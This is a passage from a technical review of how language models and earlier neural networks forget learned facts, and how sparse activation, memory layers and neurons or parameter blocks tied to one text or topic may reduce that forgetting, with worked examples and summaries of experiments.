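Language models memorise some text word for word because it appears many times in the training data. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) aims to collect such text in known neurons, so that a developer can delete it later. The paper proves two results about logits in a theoretical model where one sequence recurs during training and all the others appear once.

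The proofs need strong assumptions. The layer is linear and multiplies the input by two matrices. The first matrix stays frozen, so an input's activations never change. Training uses plain gradient steps on one example at a time. Activation vectors have length 1, and the vectors for different words are at right angles. The second matrix stays bounded in size, which keeps every word's probability between two constants, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$. No other sequence has the stored word as its next word, and every other sequence's activations have a similarity of at least $\varepsilon > 0$ with those of the stored sequence.

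The first theorem concerns the stored word's logit after $m$ steps on other sequences:

$$z_{\text{after}} \le z_{\text{before}} - \eta\,m\,\varepsilon\,c_{\min}$$

The theorem follows from the formula for the logit. Each unrelated step lowers the logit by the learning rate times the similarity of the activations times the word's probability, and the theorem replaces the similarity and the probability with their smallest allowed values. Forgetting therefore grows with the number of unrelated steps and with the similarity of the activations.

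For the second theorem, Ghosal and colleagues divide the neurons into shared ones, which are active on every sequence, and memorisation neurons, which are active on the stored sequence and on a fraction $\rho$ of the others. The model starts from zero and trains for $N$ steps, $k$ of them on the stored sequence. The contribution of each group to the stored word's logit then obeys

$$z_{\text{shared}} \le \eta k(1-c_{\min}) - \eta(N-k)\,\varepsilon\,c_{\min}$$

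$$z_{\text{rare}} \ge \eta k(1-c_{\max}) - \eta(N-k)\,\rho\,\varepsilon\,c_{\max}$$

In each line, the first term is what the repetitions add and the second is what the other sequences remove. Only the removal term for the rarely active neurons is multiplied by $\rho$, so if $\rho$ is small enough, memorised content accumulates in those neurons.

The second inequality needs two corrections. To guarantee that a certain amount remains, $\varepsilon$ has to be the largest similarity that occurs in the rare neurons, but the paper defines it as the smallest. The stored sequence's activations in the rare neurons also need to have length 1 on their own, but the paper assumes this only for the shared and rare neurons together. Both problems affect the size of the guarantee but not the reasoning.

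The guarantees are also loose. When the stored sequence takes up few of the steps, the rare neurons are guaranteed to retain more only if $\rho$ is below roughly $c_{\min}/c_{\max}$. If probabilities ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, $\rho$ would have to be under 1%. $c_{\min}$ also can't exceed one divided by the vocabulary size. With 50,000 words, a learning rate of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.5, the first theorem guarantees a loss of only 0.01 over 10,000 steps at best. The real loss depends on the probability the model gives the stored word.

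### A worked example

With a learning rate of 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 and a probability of 0.01 for the stored word in the other contexts, each unrelated step lowers the word's logit by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Over 10,000 steps, it falls by 5. A parameter active in only 1 step out of 256 takes part in about 39 of the 10,000, so its contribution falls by about 0.02.

If the model gave the word a probability of 99% and the other logits did not change, lowering the word's logit by 5 would reduce its probability to about 40%, while lowering it by 0.02 would leave it at about 99%.

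A probability of 0.01 is ordinary for one of a hundred cities in a sentence about where somebody was born, but high for an arbitrary word in an arbitrary sentence. For a rare name in unrelated text, the probability may be one in a million, and the same 10,000 steps would then lower a dense weight by only 0.0005. New facts of the same kind as the old one, with the same candidate answers, therefore cause most of the damage that occurs through this mechanism.

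The figure of 5 also assumes that the word's probability in the other contexts stays at 0.01. But if those contexts are as similar to one another as they are to the stored one, each step lowers the probability there too, so later steps push the word down less. The total loss is then $\ln(1+5)$, or about 1.8, which would leave the word's probability in the stored context at 94%.

The assumption that the stored word never comes next elsewhere matters even more. Suppose it comes next in 1% of other contexts and the model gives it a probability of exactly 1%. Over a hundred steps, 99 push its logit down in proportion to 0.01 and one pushes it up in proportion to 0.99, so the pushes cancel. So in dense weights, training on other contexts steadily pushes the stored word down only while the model overestimates its probability there.

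Learning a new fact can make a model give wrong answers in unrelated contexts. In the experiments of *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a language model learned a single text whose key word was "vermilion". It then used the word for the colour of human skin, sand and polluted water, replacing answers it had been confident in before. Further training on text about skin and sand would correct these errors, but it would also weaken the new fact because the correction changes the same dense weights. If the fact is instead stored in memory slots that the model doesn't read when it processes text about skin and sand, it causes no such errors there, so later training has none to correct.

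### Evidence that conflicting gradients cause forgetting

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the first-order formula on five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on the questions it had got wrong from four multiple-choice sets, then counted how many questions it had previously answered correctly but now got wrong. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, learned 168 of the 678 MMLU questions it had got wrong and forgot 188 of the 877 it had got right.

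For each known question, they computed the inner product of its gradient and the gradient of the new material. The formula predicts that the loss on a question will rise when this product is negative. They ranked the questions with negative products and compared the third with the most negative values to the third with values closest to zero.

| Model | Questions lost on MMLU: strongest conflict | Weakest conflict | Questions lost on MedQA (medical exams): strongest conflict | Weakest conflict |
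|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.9% | 1.4% | 62.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 37.9% | 0% | 54.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 0.9% | 46.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.6% | 0% | 42.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.2% | 0% | 12.6% | 11.1% |

The group with the strongest conflict lost more in all twenty combinations of model and question set, though the difference for Llama 3.2 3B on MedQA was tiny. So a ranking based on a first-order approximation predicted the outcome of 25 passes through the training data quite well.

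Yang and colleagues also split the inner product into the contributions of single parameters. They reported that 50% to 75% of parameters pull the old and new losses in opposite directions. That share is not very informative by itself, since two unrelated gradients would differ in sign on about half of all parameters. The summed contributions are more informative. In Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, they were +692 for the helpful parameters and −1,851 for the conflicting ones.

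They then trained the models again with the conflicting parameters frozen, repeating the comparison of signs as training went on. The models forgot no known questions in any of the twenty combinations, and they learned at least as many new ones as before. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because removing the supposed cause also removed the effect. But the method requires the gradients of everything the model should keep. When the researchers could compare against only some of the known questions, it prevented 59% to 82% of the forgetting.

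All these models are dense, so the study supports the formula but doesn't show how well sparse slots perform. The old and new questions came from the same tests and had the same format, which probably makes conflicts stronger than they would be between unrelated texts.

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways conflicts build up, which they call collision and erosion. In collision, a few steps with very large errors do concentrated damage, typically where the model was confident of one word and the training text had another. Skipping the tokens with the most extreme errors prevented much of this damage and lowered scores on the new task, GSM8K, by at most 2.6 points. In erosion, many weak conflicts in the same direction add up. Worked solutions to word problems begin with phrases like "To solve this", so training on them slowly lowered the probability that a model would answer a multiple-choice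 question with a letter. Skipping large errors hardly helped with erosion. Giving the new material a different answer format from the one worth protecting worked better.

Sparse slots should protect facts most, since facts about different things activate different slots. They should give less protection to a habit such as answering multiple-choice questions with a letter, because the tokens just before the answer are similar in every such question and probably activate similar slots.

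### A common part and a specific part

The overlap between dense activations has a part that nearly all inputs share and a part specific to each pair. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, examine what each does. In their simplest model, every fact has a key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the same for all facts and $e_i$ is a random direction of the fact's own. In high dimensions the random parts are almost at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. When the model trains on new facts, the internal vector of an old fact moves by the average of the new facts' error signals, weighted by key overlap. To the extent that those signals agree, all the old vectors shift together in one direction. The specific overlaps vary in sign and largely cancel at first.

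They found the same pattern in a transformer that had learned the biographies of invented people. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two halves, and gave people in group A answers from one half and people in group B answers from the other. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although no fact about group A appeared in training, and later declined slowly. When they subtracted the common shift from the model's logits, only the slow decline remained. New facts with answers from both halves caused no collapse, because their errors did not push in a common direction, but recall of both groups declined steadily.

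OLMo 2 1B, an existing language model, also lost old facts quickly when it trained on new ones. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Without this removal, the model recovered the old facts after training on invented people with random attributes, but not after training on real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. Palit and colleagues explain that the common direction kept helping with the product facts, so training never undid it. They note that they tested only one existing model and that the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways.

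Much of the sudden loss in dense weights is thus a loss of access, while the slower, specific drift causes the lasting damage. A memory layer should reduce both. Tokens that share only the general features of text mostly read different slots, so the common shift can't pass through the values. The exception is a component that all queries share, which raises the scores of the same slots for every token and so helps create the popular slots described above.

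How quickly a stored item is forgotten also depends on how strongly it is stored. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a sequence of artificial tasks built from known features, and measured the length of each feature's internal vector and its overlap with others. Features with short vectors and high overlap faded fastest, while those with long vectors lasted even when overlap was high. The networks also replayed some old data during training, which limits forgetting, so the effect may differ without replay. A model sees rare facts only a few times, so they are likely to be among the weakly stored ones that overlap harms most.

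### The cost: the same overlap carries transfer

Overlap appears in the formula whether the error signals agree or disagree. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) use "interference" only for a negative inner product of gradients. They call a positive one "transfer", since a step on one example then also improves the other. Sharing fewer weights lowers the potential for both, so they warn that a method that only protects old knowledge may make the model worse at using new examples later.

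Ren and colleagues used transfer to choose training data. They scored GSM8K training problems by how much the formula predicted each would help with the task, then trained two models on the top 5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 63.6% of the test problems, against 61.0% after training on a random 5%, and Llama3.2-3B solved 31.3% against 29.5%. The gains are small, but they show that different problems can overlap positively and that this overlap is predictable.

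Some methods remove overlap by projecting each update at right angles to the directions earlier tasks used. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) notes that this stops forgetting but also stops transfer, and that it uses up capacity because later tasks can't update along those directions. Forced separation can hurt in pretraining too. When Ghosal and colleagues made repeated and unrepeated texts update different neurons, the model generalised worse than with ordinary training.

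Memory layers avoid part of this problem because the rest of the transformer stays dense. Every token still trains those dense weights, which can hold what a model learns from all texts together, such as grammar or arithmetic. Some overlap between the memory slots used for different texts is also necessary. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that trains only its memory values can answer a question correctly only if it reads at least one slot for the question that it also read and updated for the training text.

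## What did earlier neural networks show about sparse activity and forgetting?

Networks that read only a few table entries for each input existed before anyone had described catastrophic forgetting. Their inventors built them to control robots or to explain how the brain stores memories. Later researchers used the same idea to reduce forgetting, and some compared sparse and dense versions of the same network.

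### Tables with overlapping cells

James Albus designed the cerebellar model articulation controller (CMAC) in 1975 to control robots. It covers the space of possible inputs with several grids, each shifted slightly from the others, and gives every box in every grid one weight. Each input falls into one box per grid. The output is the sum of those boxes' weights, and training on that input adjusts only those weights.

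Suppose there are four grids and the output for some input should rise by 1. The value in each of its four cells rises by 0.25. The output for a nearby input that shares one cell also rises by 0.25, and the output for a distant input that shares none stays the same. Training on one input therefore both helps and disturbs the outputs for its neighbours, and the width of the boxes sets how far this effect reaches. The drawback is that the grids grow quickly with the number of input dimensions. With ten boxes per dimension, a grid needs 1,000 cells for three dimensions and $10^{20}$ for twenty. Programmers usually solve this by hashing, as in Engram, so that only the cells in use take up storage.

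Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory (1988) replaces the grids with randomly scattered neurons. Each has a fixed address and a storage vector, which correspond to the key and the value of a memory slot. Kanerva used binary addresses. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, describe a version in which addresses are vectors of length 1. A neuron responds to an input if the dot product of the input and the neuron's address is at least a threshold $c$. To store a value $v$ at address $p$, the memory adds $v$ to every neuron that responds to $p$. To read with a query $q$, it sums the storage vectors of all neurons that respond to $q$:

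$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + v \ \text{ if } K_i\cdot p \ge c, \qquad y = \sum_{i:\,K_i\cdot q\,\ge\, c} V_i$$

When a query $q$ reads the memory, the value stored with pattern $p$ comes back once for every neuron that responds to both $p$ and $q$. Suppose 100 neurons respond to a query, the right pattern has written to 80 of them, and ten other patterns have each written to 5. The output then contains 80 copies of the right value and 5 copies of each of the other ten. Writing never erases anything, but noise from other patterns grows as the memory fills. Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026), in *Episodic looking*, credit Kanerva with first formalising the principle that an update to one small set of active units hardly affects the rest.

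Fixed addresses can't drift, but real data fill only a small part of the space, so many random addresses are never close to any input. Also in 1988, James Keeler proposed activating a fixed number of the closest neurons instead of all those within a fixed distance. Memory layers use the same top-$k$ rule, which makes it practical to train the addresses.

### Activation sharpening

In 1991 French started from an ordinary dense network and pushed it towards sparser activity. He attributed forgetting to the overlap between the hidden-layer activations of different inputs. His algorithm, activation sharpening, adds a step before each normal training step:

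1. The network computes its hidden activations for an input.
2. The algorithm raises the activation $A$ of the $k$ most active units to $A + \alpha(1-A)$ and lowers that of all others to $A - \alpha A$.
3. It treats the difference between the old and the sharpened activations as an error and adjusts the weights below the hidden layer to reduce it.
4. The network then trains on the example as usual.

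Two inputs that produce the activations (0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) on four hidden units have an overlap of 0.96. Sharpening one unit for each input with $\alpha = 0.2$ changes the activations to (0.76, 0.4, 0.32, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.32, 0.4, 0.76) and lowers the overlap to 0.74. Repeated sharpening alone would eventually leave each input with one active unit and reduce the overlap to zero.

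Sharpened networks still forgot, but they relearned the lost associations faster than ordinary networks did. However, a network with few active units can distinguish fewer inputs. Eight on/off units have 256 possible patterns, of which only 28 have exactly two units on. The network also generalises less because its patterns overlap less.

### Sparse distributed memory as a trainable network

Bricken and colleagues turned Kanerva's memory into a network with one hidden layer, the SDMLP, and trained it by gradient descent. The weights into the hidden layer are the addresses, and the weights out of it are the stored values. For each input, only the $k$ most active hidden neurons stay on. In most tests, $k$ was 10, out of 1,000 or 10,000 neurons. The network also subtracts the activation of the next most active neuron from each of these $k$ activations, so a neuron that is barely more active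 than that one contributes almost nothing.

Addresses and inputs have length 1, weights cannot be negative, and there are no bias terms (constants added regardless of the input). Neurons that start far from the data would never be among the top $k$, so they would never learn, like the unused slots in Lample and colleagues' memory. To prevent this, pretraining starts with all neurons active and then reduces $k$ to its final value.

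The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network trained on two classes at a time, with 2,000 passes through each pair to encourage forgetting. At the end it had to choose among all ten classes without being told which pair an image came from. A separate image model, pretrained and then frozen, converted each picture to 256 numbers, which the network received instead of pixels. The SDMLP had also been pretrained on a large general image collection.

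With 10,000 neurons, an ordinary network scored 21%, about what it would get by recognising only the last two classes, while a network trained on all ten classes together scored 93%. The SDMLP scored 71%, so sparse activity and its supporting changes closed about 70% of that gap. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored 65% alone and 86% combined with the SDMLP.

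Bricken and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time in a network of 1,000 neurons.

| Change to the SDMLP | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Allow negative weights | 57% |
| Add momentum to the gradient steps | 54% |
| Keep the top neurons' activations without subtracting | 38% |
| Start with the final $k$ | 35% |
| Use the Adam optimiser | 23% |
| Drop the length-1 rule | 20% |
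| Add bias terms to the hidden layer | 20% |
| Add bias terms to the output layer | 20% |

Removing any of several components brings back nearly complete forgetting, but the ban on negative weights accounts for only 6 points, so the paper's claim that every component is necessary is too strong. The failures have different causes. Without the length rule, a few neurons with large weights are in the top $k$ for almost every image, so each new task overwrites them. Frequently selected memory slots cause a milder form of the same problem. Momentum and Adam carry over part of earlier gradients, so they also change neurons that are currently inactive. Output bias terms grow large for the newest classes, so the network tends to predict those classes even if its stored values are intact.

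A top-$k$ rule alone isn't enough to reduce forgetting, because inputs must also spread over many neurons. A smaller $k$ reduced forgetting further, but very sparse networks were less accurate when trained on all the data at once.

### The fruit fly's circuit

Fruit flies learn to approach or avoid smells, and learning a new smell does not erase what they learned about earlier ones. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, based an algorithm on the part of the fly's brain that does this. The journal version is *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning* (2023).

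In the fly, about 50 types of input neuron feed 2,000 Kenyon cells, and each Kenyon cell receives input from about six of them, chosen at random. An inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5%, so about 100 cells represent a smell. If each smell activated a random set of 100 cells, two smells would share five on average. When a shock follows a smell, dopamine changes only the connections from that smell's 100 cells to one output neuron.

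The algorithm, FlyModel, copies both features. Its random first layer never trains. If $\phi_i$ is the activation of cell $i$ after the silencing step, an example of class $j$ changes only the weights from active cells to output $j$:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \beta\,\phi_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the learning rate, and each weight is capped at 1. The test combined ten classes of handwritten digits with ten of clothing and presented them in ten pairs, with a single pass through the data. Shen and colleagues recorded accuracy on each pair right after training on it, then measured how much of that accuracy was lost by the end. An ordinary network lost nearly all of it, EWC lost 27 percentage points on average, and the FlyModel lost 7.

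They also tested the two features separately. With sparse activity and frozen connections to the other outputs, final accuracy was 75%. With sparse activity but ordinary training of the output layer, it was 54%. Two versions with dense activity, one with the frozen connections and one without, averaged 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing among twenty classes. Freezing therefore helped on this test only when activity was sparse. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, the sparse versions scored 41% with freezing and 21% without.

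The ordinary output layer did worse because its training also lowers the weights to wrong classes. If two similar images from different classes share active cells, training on the newer one weakens those cells' links to the older class. The FlyModel only strengthens connections, so a shared cell ends up linked to both. Language models lack this second protection because their softmax loss lowers the scores of wrong words.

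Shen and colleagues estimate that if a fraction $\rho$ of the cells is active and two inputs have a cosine similarity of $s$, their codes share at most about $\rho^{\,1-s}$ of their active cells. This assumes dense random connections, but the fly's sparse ones behave similarly. With 5% of cells active, the limit is about 22% for inputs with a similarity of 0.5 and 74% for inputs with a similarity of 0.9. In Lin and colleagues' memory layer, where each token reads 0.012% of the slots, the limits would be about 1% and 41% if the keys were random. Extreme sparsity therefore separates moderately similar inputs very well, but very similar inputs can still share many slots.

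### Sparse autoencoders as a yardstick for change

Since 2026, several groups have used sparse autoencoders to limit forgetting in models whose own activity is dense. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, with only a few active, and can rebuild the original vector from them. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated concepts, while a feature more often responds to one. The autoencoder stays frozen and is used only to measure how far the model's activations have moved, so that a penalty can limit the movement.

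Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAE-FD*, tested a penalty meant to reduce forgetting in Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models with LoRA on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks such as summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying German text. After each task they stored the model's last-layer activations on 200 examples. During later tasks, the penalty kept the features for those examples close to their stored values. Llama 2's score on earlier tasks fell by an average of 18.5 points without the penalty and 0.46 points with it.

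Their control experiment suggests that sparse features account for only part of this protection. When the penalty compared raw activations, with no autoencoder, Vicuna lost 0.96 points (against 0.69 with features) and Mistral lost 3.33 (against 1.47). Both raw-activation losses are small next to 18.5, though that figure comes from another model. Most of the protection probably comes from keeping the model's activations close to stored ones, in any form.

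Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, compared a feature penalty with a weight penalty more directly. One variant of the feature penalty stores no old data. It lets the current task's features change and penalises larger changes in all others. The other variant penalises feature changes on stored activations from earlier tasks. The table gives the average score across all tasks at the end of training, on a scale of 0 to 1. MedCL is a sequence of ten biomedical tasks.

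| Method | TRACE, Gemma 2 9B | TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | MedCL, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
| EWC (weight penalty) | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| Feature penalty, no old data | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.501 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| Feature penalty, stored activations | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.602 | 0.509 |

Without old data, penalising features beat penalising weights by only 0.011 to 0.024, and for Gemma on TRACE the difference is within the variation between training runs. O-LoRA, which gives each task its own small matrices at right angles to those of earlier tasks, beat the variant without old data in all three columns, but it must store more matrices with every task.

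Ning and colleagues also tested whether features separate tasks better than neurons do. They took the 5% of features and the 5% of neurons most relevant to each of two tasks, and trained a simple classifier to predict each feature's or neuron's task from its output direction. On TRACE, the classifier scored 0.88 for features and 0.50 for neurons, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This fits the view that unrelated tasks share neurons but use partly different features. The comparison is imperfect because they chose features by activity and neurons by how much the loss depended on their weights.

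Results from image models are similar. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) trained a new autoencoder after each task and penalised the changes in a stored image's activation vector that would most alter its sparse code. On CIFAR-100 with a pretrained model, the penalty alone gave 28% final accuracy. Adding replay of stored old images raised this to 72%, and also keeping the penalties from all earlier tasks raised it to 76%. The best conventional method reached 64% but used less memory. The autoencoders in the main experiments had fewer features than the activations had dimensions, and larger ones worked about equally well, so the benefit here doesn't seem to depend on splitting activations into many separate concepts.

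### What carries over to language models

The SDMLP and the FlyModel store values in the same way as a memory layer, so their results are good evidence for the basic mechanism. Large language models show the same pattern. When Lin and colleagues trained only selected memory slots on new facts, the model's NaturalQuestions score fell by 11%, compared with 89% after full finetuning.

The size of the effect in the small networks doesn't carry over to language models. In the image tests, old classes never came up again after the network had trained on them, so every later step could make it less likely to predict them. The words of a language keep recurring in new text, so some of these changes cancel out. Ordinary language models therefore rarely forget as completely as the network that scored 21%.

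The inputs were also unusually easy to separate, because both models worked on features from a frozen, pretrained image network. Shen and colleagues say that such preprocessing is essential when the classes are not well separated in the raw data. Facts in text, such as the capitals of Chile and Peru, can be much more similar to each other.

When Bricken and colleagues trained the image network together with the sparse layer instead of freezing it, many neurons died and the network no longer kept what it had learned. They suspect that constant change in the sparse layer's inputs was the cause. The dense layers below a memory layer also keep changing during ordinary continued training unless they are frozen.

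Sparse activity itself depends less on task boundaries, since neither the SDMLP nor the FlyModel needs to know when a new task begins. EWC and the sparse-autoencoder methods that store activations do need task boundaries, because they record the model's state at the end of each task. A continuous stream of web text isn't divided into tasks, so someone would have to choose when to record the state.

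## Does rare activation protect rare facts during pretraining?

Rare activation probably does protect rare facts, but in the experiments with the largest gains, the improvement could also come from extra room to store facts. A rare fact appears only occasionally during pretraining, with updates on thousands of other texts in between. Parameters that are active for only a small share of texts should lose less between appearances.

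### How a model learns a fact and loses it again

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked individual facts through pretraining. They resumed training OLMo, an open language model, from saved intermediate versions. Every 100 steps, they replaced some of the ordinary text in a batch with passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, some in ten paraphrases, and some only once. Training then continued on ordinary text. They measured the model's log probability for the key words in 1,800 test sentences.

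Each time the model trained on a passage, the log probability jumped. It then sank again while the model trained on other text. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain remained $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t)-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the key words, so $R$ is 1 when the whole gain remains and 0 when none does. $R$ fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of $t$, so a model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The paper calls this a power law, but its fitted curve is logarithmic. The line was steeper after ten identical passages than after ten paraphrases. For sentences copied from the passage, the slopes were 0.25 and 0.21, respectively.

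If $R$ always reaches zero before the next passage about a fact, the model starts from scratch each time and never learns the fact. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest interval between passages at which the model can still learn the fact. Measured in tokens, the threshold was dozens of times shorter with 128 sequences per batch than with 2,048.

A simplified calculation shows why the losses matter so much. Suppose each sighting of a fact adds $g$ to its log probability, and a share $r$ of the accumulated gain survives until the next sighting. After many sightings, the gain that remains just before the next one approaches

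$$g\,(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \frac{g\,r}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ the gain levels off at $g$, and with $r = 0.9$ at $9g$. After that, more training at the same frequency adds nothing, because each sighting only replaces what the model has lost since the previous one. A new design can help rare facts by raising $g$ or $r$, but only raising $r$ reduces forgetting.

Real facts follow this pattern loosely. *LMEnt* (2025) compares versions of a model saved 20,000 steps apart and counts how often a fact's subject and answer occurred together in the training text between those steps. The models learned 8% of the facts that occurred one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that occurred more than a thousand times. These counts are imprecise because a text can mention both Chile and Santiago without identifying Santiago as the capital.

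Average loss can also hide whether a model learns and retains facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes continued pretraining of a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA. Perplexity on the new documents fell and then levelled off, but recall of their facts peaked after three to five passes, then collapsed. Common entities went through cycles of learning and forgetting. Rare entities showed small, brief gains, and several were never learned.

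### Neurons tied to one text

Ghosal and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that memorised text collects in rarely active neurons, also tested this prediction in training. Their method, MemSinks, sets aside a pool of rarely active neurons. A fixed rule uses each text's identifier to choose neurons from the pool, so the same text activates the same pool neurons every time it appears.

The experiment used a GPT-2-style model of 344 million parameters and TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The shared group had 70% of the neurons, and each story activated 30% of the pool. A pool neuron was therefore active for three stories in ten, far more often than a typical slot in a large memory layer.

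In the most direct test, one story appeared every 40 gradient steps among ordinary stories. With standard training, the loss on that story still swung widely late in training as the model repeatedly learned and forgot it. With tied neurons, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower, as expected if $r$ were higher.

The test compares only two curves for a single story. The tied neurons also give the model information it lacks in standard training. Few other stories activate nearly the same neurons, so the combination helps identify the story. Part of the lower loss may come from the model recognizing the story more easily.

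In a second experiment, the training data contained 100 stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 that appeared once. Standard training brought the loss on the repeated stories close to zero. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off the pool in the model with tied neurons, the loss on those stories rose to about two thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. With the pool off, the loss fell early in training and rose again later, so the shared neurons first memorised part of the stories and then lost it, even though the stories kept recurring.

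This probably happened because the size of a gradient depends on the whole model's error. Once the pool neurons predict a story well, the error on it is small, so the shared neurons receive little correction from that story while other stories keep changing them.

The method also worked on mostly ordinary web text, in models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained on one and two billion tokens. Switching off the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still predicted new stories about as well as models with standard training.

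The method failed in two situations. When each story activated 70% of the pool, the pool no longer isolated the memorised text, presumably because other stories overwrote it too often. The method also isolated much less when 50% of repetitions had a wrong identifier, though it still worked when up to 10% did. A wrong identifier activates a different set of neurons, which hold little of what the model stored for that story. A memory layer has no identifiers and selects slots by content, so a reworded fact may cause the same problem if its query selects different slots.

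In the stricter separation that worsened generalisation, repeated and unrepeated stories updated different neurons. This made updates sparse, but all neurons were still active for every text. The model learned more slowly because the general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories.

Switching off the memorisation neurons then raised the loss on new stories further, and this damage grew during training. Both groups contribute to every prediction, so the general neurons had learned to compensate for the memorisation neurons' output. The paper proves a lower bound on this damage for a simple linear network. The bound grows for roughly the first $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then shrinks, so it does not show that the damage keeps growing. MemSinks avoided both problems because its shared neurons learned from every story and often had to work without any given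 pool neuron.

### One block of parameters per topic

Pouransari and colleagues at Apple applied the idea at a much larger scale. They gave each cluster of similar documents its own block of parameters, so a block belongs to a topic instead of a single text. A small, separately trained model turns each document into 384 numbers, which determine its place in a four-level tree of clusters. At test time, the system places the text of the question in the tree the same way. At each level it compares the text with 16 cluster centres and follows the closest, making 64 comparisons in all.

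A block at level $l$ trains on only one text in $16^l$, whereas the main model, which the paper calls the anchor, trains on every text. The version with a 160-million-parameter anchor uses three of the four levels:

| Level | Blocks | Parameters per block | Parameters in the level | Share of texts that train one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 | 164 million | 0.16 billion | all |
| 1 | 16 | 13.8 million | 0.22 billion | 1 in 16 |
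| 2 | 256 | 3.4 million | 0.88 billion | 1 in 256 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.86 million | 3.5 billion | 1 in 4,096 |

These are shares of texts, and each training step covers many texts. With 1,024 sequences in a batch, an average first-level block gets 64 of them and an average second-level block gets four, so both change in nearly every step. An average third-level block changes in about one step in five. So in the first two levels, any protection has to come mainly from the similarity of the texts in a cluster.

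The clearest gain was on a test that asked for the atomic numbers of the 118 chemical elements. Pouransari and colleagues sorted the elements by how often their names occur in the training data. On the rarest fifth, about 24 elements, a plain model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right (about 4 elements), and the same model with memory blocks got 83% (about 20). The model with memory had also trained on 2.2 trillion tokens instead of 1.1 trillion.

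A control with the 410-million-parameter model suggests the extra training mattered little. Pouransari and colleagues also trained a plain version on 2.2 trillion tokens, and its average over seven knowledge benchmarks rose only from 40.9% to 41.1%. The version with memory blocks reached 45.9% after the same total training.

Another control matched the number of parameters in use. The researchers trained a generic block that was the same for every document and as large as the fetched blocks combined. They trained it on one text in 17, about as many as one first-level block.

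| Anchor | Memory bank | Parameters fetched | Plain model, 1.1 trillion tokens | With generic block | With fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 4.6 billion | 18 million | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 12.7 billion | 50 million | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 21.1 billion | 153 million | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

The fetched blocks beat the generic one by 3.6 to 4.6 points, so most of the gain came from matching the parameters to the topic. The advantage was larger on obscure facts. On TriviaQA, the 410-million-parameter model scored 17.2% without memory, 19.5% with the generic block and 28.4% with fetched blocks. On six benchmarks that need only common knowledge, the generic block scored 55.5% and the fetched blocks 56.1%, both higher than the plain model with the longer training (53.2%). Pouransari and colleagues suggest that the anchor had more room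 for common knowledge because the blocks stored the rare facts.

To test whether the facts were in the matching blocks, the researchers cut off access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank. The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. They also gave a 160-million-parameter model blocks from neighbouring clusters. On a set of easy school science questions, it scored 60.9% with the right block, 55.5% with no memory and an average of 55.5% with the 15 neighbouring blocks (55.8% if the right block is included), so the neighbouring blocks did not help. On a harder set, they kept about a third of the gain.

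Both tests show where the knowledge is stored, but neither measures forgetting. The facts could be in those blocks because little else overwrites them there, or because the bank added billions of parameters to store them in.

### Protection or extra room?

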